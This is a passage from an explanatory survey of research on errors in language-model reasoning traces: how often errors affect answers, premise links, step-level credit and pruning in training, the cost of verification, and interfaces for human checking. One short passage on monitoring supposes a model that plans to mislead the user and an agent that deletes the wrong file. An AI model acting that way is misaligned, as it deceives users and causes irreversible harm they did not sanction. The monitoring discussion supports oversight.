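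| Model | Errors on AIME | Unused | Errors on GPQA | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 123 | 79.7% | 3,398 | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 | 89.3% | 2,928 | 86.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 63.9% | 1,409 | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 83 | 33.7% | 438 | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 200 | 90.0% | 405 | 28.9% |

When all the reasoning models' errors are pooled, 82.8% are unused, 6.0% neglected and 11.2% propagated. The ordinary models mostly had a smaller share of unused errors, but one of them, DeepSeek-V3, had the highest share in the table on AIME, so unused errors aren't peculiar to reasoning models.

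Errors can do a lot of harm even if only a small share of them propagate. QwQ made about 17 errors per GPQA question, and an average of nearly two per question contributed to a wrong answer.

### How far to trust the figures

Models supplied both the links and the verdicts, and either could be wrong. When the researchers checked 30 errors marked as unused, 3 looked unused only because of a missed link. In 12 of the other cases the model had switched to another approach, in 10 it had corrected the mistake, in 3 it had rejected an assumption, and in 2 the step was an irrelevant fact. If missed links accounted for the same 10% of all errors marked as unused, the reported share would fall from 79.6% to about 72%. With a sample of 30, the true rate of missed links could be as high as 27%, which would lower the share to 58%.

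False alarms are a second problem. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, saw the earlier steps within two links of the one it was judging. Of 153 errors it reported, people considered 61.4% clear errors, 19.0% "somewhat" errors and 19.6% not errors. Even if all the false alarms were among the unused errors, about three quarters of the remaining errors would be unused, or roughly 65% after also allowing for the 10% of missed links.

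The evidence for the neglected group is weaker. If the judge wrongly rejects a sound step behind a right answer, the step looks like a neglected error. False alarms are about three times as common as neglected errors, so many neglected errors may not be errors. A real error can also fall into this group for a harmless reason. A model might reach $156.80 by two separate methods, one of them faulty, and state the answer once. The graph would link the answer to both methods without recording that either one was enough.

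As a further test, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.1 build new graphs for DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces. The unused share barely moved, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but neglected errors rose from 3.7% to 9.2% and propagated errors fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The researchers attribute this partly to GPT-5.1 missing links, but that explanation doesn't fit well, because missed links should have increased the unused share. The finding that most errors are unused is therefore much better supported than the split between neglected and propagated errors. None of these tests measures how many errors the judge missed, or whether the missed ones reached an answer.

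Two other studies give reasons to doubt that models usually recover from mistakes. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) cuts traces into steps at the word "Alternatively", so the first step is often a whole attempt at the problem. When that attempt was wrong, the final answer was usually wrong too. A hard question could cause both errors, so this doesn't prove that the first caused the second. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) gives more direct evidence, because the researchers planted the errors. Every model they tested could sometimes correct itself, but all except DeepSeek-R1 became meaningfully less accurate.

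### Human judgments of long traces

Human annotators also found many unhelpful steps in DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long traces in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. He, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* They divided each trace into an average of 16 sections, and annotators marked which sections contained errors and which helped towards the right answer. On average, 27% of the sections didn't help, and 67.8% of the models' reflections were useless. The researchers had selected traces that probably contained errors, so these shares may be higher than in ordinary use.

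DeltaBench also shows that the verdicts can be unreliable even before any rule combines them. The best verifier, GPT-4-turbo, read whole traces and found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it reported were faulty. Scores fell as traces got longer. Reward models, which judged the sections in order, scored lower overall, but their scores varied less with trace length. All these verifiers are now old, and Lee and colleagues' judge was much more precise, though it checked smaller steps on different traces.

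### Corrections and refuted assumptions

Reasoning models check intermediate steps about three times as often as finished answers. In Lee and colleagues' traces, when a later step explicitly corrected an earlier one, 64% of the original steps were correct, as were 84% of the corrections. The corrections were also more likely to support a correct final answer (20% versus 5%).

These figures imply that the model often "corrects" steps that were already right. In at least 48% of the pairs, the judge must have accepted both versions, which is odd if they contradict each other. Some verdicts or "attack" links are probably wrong, and some corrections may only reword or refine a step. The improvement is evidence that corrections help, but a program shouldn't treat "wait" as proof of an error. Plain expressions of doubt don't prove one either. Steps that the reasoning models rejected were still correct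 45.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps they were unsure of and 78.1% for steps they approved of.

A trace format could record corrections explicitly. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to write a marked error-detection step, followed by a corrected step that replaces the faulty one. A checker can then tell which version to keep without recovering an "attack" link.

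Refuted assumptions need different treatment because the ancestor rule can fail on them. For example, a model might write, "Suppose the crates brought $180. Then each cost $36. But each cost $30, so they didn't bring $180." The first two statements are false, and a naive checker would mark both as errors. The conclusion depends on them, so the ancestor rule would reject a valid argument.

Natural deduction avoids this by closing the subproof. The conclusion then depends on the assumption leading to a contradiction, no longer on the assumption itself. A checker could do the same by judging "each cost $36" as "*if* the crates brought $180, each cost $36", which is true. It would have to identify where the assumption stops applying. ReasoningFlow's labels mark where assumptions begin, and its two patterns for proof by contradiction and trying cases cover 41.9% of these assumptions. The checker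 would need another way to find where the rest stop applying.

### When an unused error still matters

Someone who only wants to know whether the answer is justified can ignore a mistake like A. It matters more to someone training the model, because rewarding the whole trace also rewards the mistake.

A common way to label training steps makes this worse. The model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step counts as correct if a continuation reaches the right answer. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right answer from a wrong step by correcting itself. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) therefore uses a language model to look for later corrections and decide whether the original step was itself correct.

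People who monitor traces also need to see the steps that the answer doesn't depend on. A plan to mislead the user is worth knowing about even if the model abandoned it. And when steps are actions, abandoning an approach may not undo its effects. If an agent deletes the wrong file and then finishes the task another way, the file is still deleted.

Recording uncertain links would help in these settings. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) has the model give each link a confidence from 0 to 1 and leave out links below 0.3. A cautious checker could treat an error as used if any chain of links, even a low-confidence one, connects it to the answer, and send that chain to a person.

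### Rewarding and pruning steps by their links

Developers can also use the links to decide which steps to reinforce. In GRPO, a common training method, a model answers each problem several times, and training reinforces every part of the answers that score above the group's average, so useful steps and dead ends get the same credit. In *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead assign credit according to which steps the answer depends on.

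Claude Haiku 4.5 first labels the links in each answer as support, context or repetition. The final answer starts with a responsibility of 1, and each step passes its responsibility back to the steps it uses:

$$\mathrm{resp}(i) = \sum_{j \text{ uses } i} \frac{\gamma_{ij}}{\sum_{p}\gamma_{pj}}\,\mathrm{resp}(j).$$

The weight $\gamma$ is highest for support, lower for context and zero for repetition. The sum in the denominator runs over all the steps $p$ that $j$ uses. If we count only premise links between the model's own steps in the corrected shop accounts, H starts with 1, of which half goes to F and half to G. G's half then goes to F, which brings F's total to 1. Half of that goes to #6 and half to E, while A and B get nothing.

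Responsibility alone would also reward a wrong step that supports a whole line of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second signal, which measures whether each step raises or lowers the model's probability of the known right answer. Responsibility adjusts the credit only mildly, and a step with no responsibility still gets 70% of the usual credit under the settings in their ablation tests.

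Those tests include a control that the checking experiments lacked. The control assigns the same responsibility scores to the wrong steps. The results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over four sets of maths problems.

| Training | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.9% | 352 |
| Without responsibility | 78.3% | 459 |
| Without the second signal | 81.3% | 370 |
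| Responsibility shuffled among steps | 79.1% | 340 |
| Random responsibility | 78.5% | 343 |

Shuffling lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, so the model benefited from having the credit on the right steps. It didn't make the answers longer, so the shortening can't be attributed to accurate links. The share of steps with no route to the answer also fell, from 20–25% under ordinary GRPO to 5–6%, and this result held across three different models used to label the links. On a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the method was 2.0 to 5.4 points more accurate than GRPO but produced longer answers.

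Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) remove unproductive checks from reasoning traces before training on them (*Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*). A language model turns each trace into a graph and labels every step as progress or review. A program then deletes review steps that lead to fewer than two later steps or come in the last tenth of the graph's depth. After training on the shortened traces, and further training that favoured short correct ones, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used 43% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.0%. The 1.5B version also improved on average, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 30.8% to 26.7%.

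The program prunes a trace only after it is complete. It deletes a check that confirms a correct figure because no later step uses the result, but it keeps the check that found the crates' mistake because later steps do use that result. When the model is generating a trace, it has to choose whether to make a check before the result is available. Training on pruned traces could therefore teach it to skip some checks that would have found errors, and Yuan and colleagues' averages don't show how often that happens.

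For agents, some links can come from records of their actions. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) traces which files and other resources each command reads and writes, then gives more weight to commands whose effects reach something the final test inspects. The weights change the size of the reward or penalty but never its sign, so in a failed run the highest-weighted commands receive the largest penalties, even if they were correct. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards progress through a graph of the task's requirements, and flattening that graph into a chain lowered performance. *AttnSR* (2026) builds its graph from the model's attention to earlier steps when it makes later decisions. Attention may reflect what influenced the model, but causal scores match textual links only weakly, so attention is a doubtful guide to which steps justify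 the result.

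## What the checking costs in model calls, text and human time

Premise links should reduce the work of checking by giving the verifier less to read. The table shows how many statements the verifier reads under each method, including the step it judges. It covers the shop's accounts and a trace of 456 steps, the average length of QwQ-32B's traces on AIME problems.

| Method | Calls, shop | Statements read, shop | Calls, long trace | Statements read, long trace |
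|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trace checking | 1 | 10 | 1 | 456 |
| Stepwise full-context checking | 5 | 40 | 456 | about 104,000 |
| Premises-only checking, links already available | 5 | 15 | 456 | 1,000 to 1,400 |
| Recovering the links, one query per step | 5 | 40 | 456 | about 104,000 |
| Recovery plus premises-only checking | 10 | 55 | 912 | about 105,000 |

The range for the long trace comes from Lee and colleagues' graphs, which average 1.3 to 2.0 incoming links per step. At those rates, 456 steps have about 600 to 900 premises, and the verifier also reads the steps themselves.

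If a problem has $g$ given statements and its solution has $n$ steps with an average of $d$ premises each, the totals are

$$\text{full context: } ng + \frac{n(n+1)}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{premises only: } n(1+d).$$

The amount of text a verifier reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps if it sees the full context, but only in proportion to the number of steps if it sees just the premises. However, a query that recovers a step's premises has to show the model everything before that step, which is the same text a full-context verifier reads. Recovering the links this way and then checking each step once therefore always involves more reading than full-context checking, by 38% on the shop's accounts and about 1% on the long trace. Querying every pair of steps would be worse, at about 104,000 calls for the long trace.

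If a single query covered all the links, the model would read the trace only once to recover them, so recovery and checking would require reading 25 statements in the shop's accounts example. Lee and colleagues chose one query per step because it shortened the model's output and improved the annotations.

PARC, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, also involves more reading than the premises-only row suggests, because its logic call always includes the full question and a separate arithmetic call reads each step again. On the shop's accounts, the checks alone would take ten calls and read 40 statements. Recovering the links would double the number of statements read.

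### When recovered links save work

Recovered links start to save reading when the checker uses them more than once. Suppose the verifier judges each step of the shop's accounts twice, to compare its verdicts. Checking with full context then requires reading 80 statements, while recovering the links and checking twice with only the premises requires reading 70. With the three votes per step that Ling and colleagues used, the totals are 120 and 85. On the long trace, three votes per step would require reading about 313,000 statements with full context and at most about 108,000 with recovered links.

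Using a cheaper model to recover the links could also save money, since the expensive verifier would then read only the premises. But weaker models may miss more links.

A program can save calls as well as reading by working backwards from the answer. It recovers the answer's premises, then the premises of those steps, and so on, skipping the steps it never reaches. If the answer depended on 91 of the 456 steps, spread evenly through the trace, this would take 91 recovery queries and 91 checks. The model would read about 21,000 statements in total, a fifth of the full-context total. The method would miss errors elsewhere in the trace, so it suits someone who only wants to know whether the answer is justified. It would save nothing on the shop's accounts, where the answer depends on every step.

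If the links are needed only to trace errors, separate recovery queries may be unnecessary. A full-context verifier could name each step's premises in the same reply as its verdict, which would add a few words of output and no extra input.

### Caching, citations and early stopping

Counting statements can overstate the cost of full-context checking, because its calls repeat much of the same text. If every prompt starts with the trace so far, the provider can store the processed text and charge less for reading it again. If stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, full-context checking of the shop's accounts would cost as much as reading 13 new statements, compared with 15 for premises-only checking. On the long trace, it would cost as much as reading about 10,800, still roughly eight to ten times the premises-only figure. Recovery queries would get the same discount because they repeat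 the same text.

Making the model cite its premises as it writes avoids the queries needed to recover the links afterwards, but it makes the solution longer. In Natural Program, the model copies out the given statements before it starts, so it writes ten statements for the shop's accounts instead of five. If writing one statement counts as reading three, the five extra statements count as reading 15. The checks add another 15, for a total of 30 plus the citations themselves, which is still below the 40 for full-context checking without caching.

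A checker can also make fewer calls by stopping at the first error, as *Graph of Verification* does. On the shop's accounts it would stop after #7, having made two calls and read 13 statements with full context or 4 with premises only, but it would miss any native error in a later step. Early stopping works poorly on long traces in which the model corrects itself, because the checker might stop at a mistake the answer doesn't depend on.

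Grouping neighbouring steps reduces the number of calls on sound traces too. If the verifier judged ten steps of the long trace at a time, it would make 46 calls and read about 10,800 statements, even if each call included everything earlier. Grouping needs no links, but each call covers several inferences, which loses some of the benefit of checking one step at a time.

### Token counts and prices

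*Graph of Verification* reports measured costs for Qwen2.5-32B at $0.0003 per thousand input tokens and $0.0009 per thousand output tokens. The stepwise verifier received a single equation per call for the number triangles and all the earlier paragraphs for the GSM8K solutions.

| Task | Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 number triangles | Whole trace | 237,654 | 76,622 | $0.140 |
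| 500 number triangles | Stepwise | 264,687 | 1,388,141 | $1.329 |
| 400 GSM8K solutions | Whole trace | 210,860 | 42,157 | $0.101 |
| 400 GSM8K solutions | Stepwise | 578,592 | 208,820 | $0.362 |

Stepwise checking cost 9.5 times as much as whole-trace checking on the triangles and 3.6 times as much on GSM8K. Nearly all the extra cost on the triangles came from the verifier's output, which grew from an average of 153 tokens per triangle to 2,776 and made up 94% of the stepwise bill. Its input grew by only 11%. Since the whole-trace verifier wrote so little, it was probably cheap partly because it did less checking.

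On GSM8K, input made up just under half of the stepwise cost. Even if premise links had eliminated the input, the output would have cost $0.188, nearly twice the price of whole-trace checking. So for short solutions, links can't make stepwise checking as cheap as whole-trace checking unless the verifier also produces less output. Input matters more on a long trace. With 456 steps, the average full-context call would include about 228 earlier statements, while the verifier's reply might be no longer than for a short solution.

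Lee and colleagues call their automatic annotation costly. They chose frontier models because they put quality ahead of price. They suggest training smaller models on the resulting data, and point out that many uses don't need the whole graph. For example, someone who only wants to separate reasoning from comments can use the step labels without the links.

Lee and colleagues used the links to shorten the input to the model that judged the steps. They gave it only the earlier steps within two links of the current one, perhaps three to six statements per step. For a 456-step trace, that is about 1,400 to 2,700 statements in total, compared with about 104,000 if every earlier step were included each time. This was a net saving because they had already built the graphs to study the structure of the traces.

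The pipeline in *When the Chain Breaks* does more work on each step. It finds the step's premises, searches the web for evidence about factual claims, translates the step into logic and turns the result into a program for a solver. Only 1,171 of the 2,030 sentences in the paper's 13 test traces were verifiable, so skipping the rest could avoid about 42% of the premise queries. The researchers still describe delay as a problem, since such traces often exceed 100 steps.

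### Rechecking only what a repair affects

Links can also save work after someone repairs a step. Suppose the shop's owner corrects #7 to $150 and updates the later figures. A premises-only checker has to judge #7 again, along with #8, #9 and #10, which depend on it. Only #6 keeps its old verdict, so this takes 13 statements, compared with 15 for rechecking the whole solution. A full-context checker without links could recheck everything from #7 onwards, which is the same four steps, but it would need 34 statements. Links would save more in a trace with many branches, where a repair to one approach leaves the others untouched.

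Sometimes a verdict changes but the text doesn't, for example when a person accepts a step the verifier rejected. In a method like PARC, the verdicts on later steps still hold because the verifier judged each inference assuming its premises were correct. A program only has to recalculate which steps inherit an error, which requires no model calls.

*Learning to Formulate* (Ding and Shang, 2026) measured the savings from reuse in a system for designing AI chips and their software. A language-model agent refines a design in stages, and a solver checks that each stage correctly implements the one before. The system records which definitions, assumptions and earlier proofs each proof depends on. After a change, it rechecks the changed items and everything that depends on them, in order, and reuses the rest.

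For a five-stage design of a matrix multiplication, reuse reduced the number of solver queries from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.51 times as fast. This was a favourable case, because each new stage left the earlier ones unchanged. When the agent edited existing programs, reuse made checking only 1.25 times as fast. Neither speedup includes the time to generate and compile the programs, so the overall speedup would be smaller.

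Ding and Shang prove that this kind of reuse is safe if the dependency graph has no loops and no missing dependencies, and if the system rechecks every affected item and accepts a result only when it has accepted the premises. Links that a model recovers from ordinary prose don't meet the condition that no dependencies are missing. If the shop's graph lacked the link from #7 to #8, a program would not recheck the takings after the repair. It could keep an outdated "correct" verdict on $276 even though the crates now bring $150. A checker that reuses verdicts therefore depends more on recall than one that rechecks everything.

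### Whether graphs help people check

The interface in *When the Chain Breaks* shows a trace as a row of steps, with red arcs from errors to the steps they affect. A second view groups the steps into sections, and clicking a step that the pipeline marked as a logical error shows its premises. One participant, a mathematics student, used these links to trace a wrong answer through a 97-step subtraction problem. She found that the trace included a plan to borrow from the thousands digit, but the model never reduced that digit.

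Sixteen people tried the interface in sessions of about 50 minutes, which included a tutorial and two traces. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 6.25 on average for locating errors, 5.81 for showing premise links clearly and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. One participant complained that with many crossing lines "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". The study had no comparison group reading plain text and reported only ratings, not detection rates or times, so it doesn't establish that the graphs made checking faster or more accurate.

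Users also have to review false alarms. The pipeline found 80% of the errors in the test traces, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were errors, so a user would review about three flagged steps for each real error. About 44% of the false alarms came from mistaken verdicts on earlier steps, which the program passed along the links. A user who traces a group of flags back to one mistaken verdict can dismiss them together.

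Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared graphs with plain text in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They randomly assigned students to one of four displays and analysed the results of 125. Each student checked ten GSM8K solutions of four to seven steps. Nine of the solutions contained a planted error.

| Display | Judged the solution correctly | Located the faulty step | Average time per solution |
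|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Compared with students given plain text, those given the graph located 19 percentage points more of the errors, and those given interactive text without a graph located 13 points more. The interactive text showed one step at a time, summarized the problem and gave each quantity its own colour. The graph had these features too, and students using it located 6 points more of the errors than those with interactive text. Zhou and colleagues don't report whether that 6-point lead was statistically significant, but the graph's 5-point lead in judging whether solutions were correct was not. As with language-model verifiers, much of the benefit may come from breaking the solution up. The links may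 contribute less, and their contribution is less certain.

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, better than any group's average. Each student also saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. Locating the error is a better test, since a student inclined to reject solutions would still have to find the faulty step.

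The average time for ten solutions fell from 10.8 minutes with plain text to 9.7 with the graph, but no two displays differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time. At least two of these are probably copying errors, which is another reason not to rely on the time saving.

Even a small saving in human time could justify recovering the links. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) paid participants in *Graphionale* an average of about $8.85 an hour. At that rate, the 6.8 seconds saved by reading the graph instead of plain text would be worth 1.7 cents, if the difference is real. The stepwise check of a GSM8K solution in *Graph of Verification* cost less than a tenth of a cent, and recovering the links with the same model should cost a similar amount. Recovery can therefore be worthwhile when a person reads the result,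 even if it is too expensive for a single automatic check. Adding the links by hand would not be worthwhile, because annotators needed about 20 minutes per question to build the entailment trees of Dalvi and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues also isolated the effect of the display better than Zhou and colleagues did. They had GPT-5.4 produce a map of each argument, then showed it either as a graph or as text with headings and bullet points. The graph shortened each statement to a phrase and showed the full wording when people hovered over it. In sessions averaging 47 minutes, 204 people answered 15 questions, read the model's reasoning and could then revise their answers. The reasoning supported a wrong answer on five of the questions.

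On logic puzzles in words, people with the graph accepted the model's wrong answers 14 percentage points less often and replaced them with the right answer 13 points more often. The benefit came from the hard questions, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. However, the share of all hard questions on which people correctly accepted or rejected the model's answer rose by only 6 points, which was not quite significant. These results imply that the graph also made people reject correct answers about 4 points more often. PARC's verifiers also found more errors but rejected more correct steps.

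The graph made people worse at visual puzzles that involved completing a pattern of shapes. They rejected correct answers 19 points more often and corrected wrong ones 23 points less often. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the graph turned visual details into abstract statements that people then had to match to the picture. Premise links show which statements support a conclusion, but people still have to check statements about shapes against the picture.

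People's preferences did not match which display worked better. They were less satisfied with the graph on the word puzzles, where it helped, and more satisfied with it on the visual puzzles, where it hindered them. They found the graph more demanding than the text on both kinds of puzzle.
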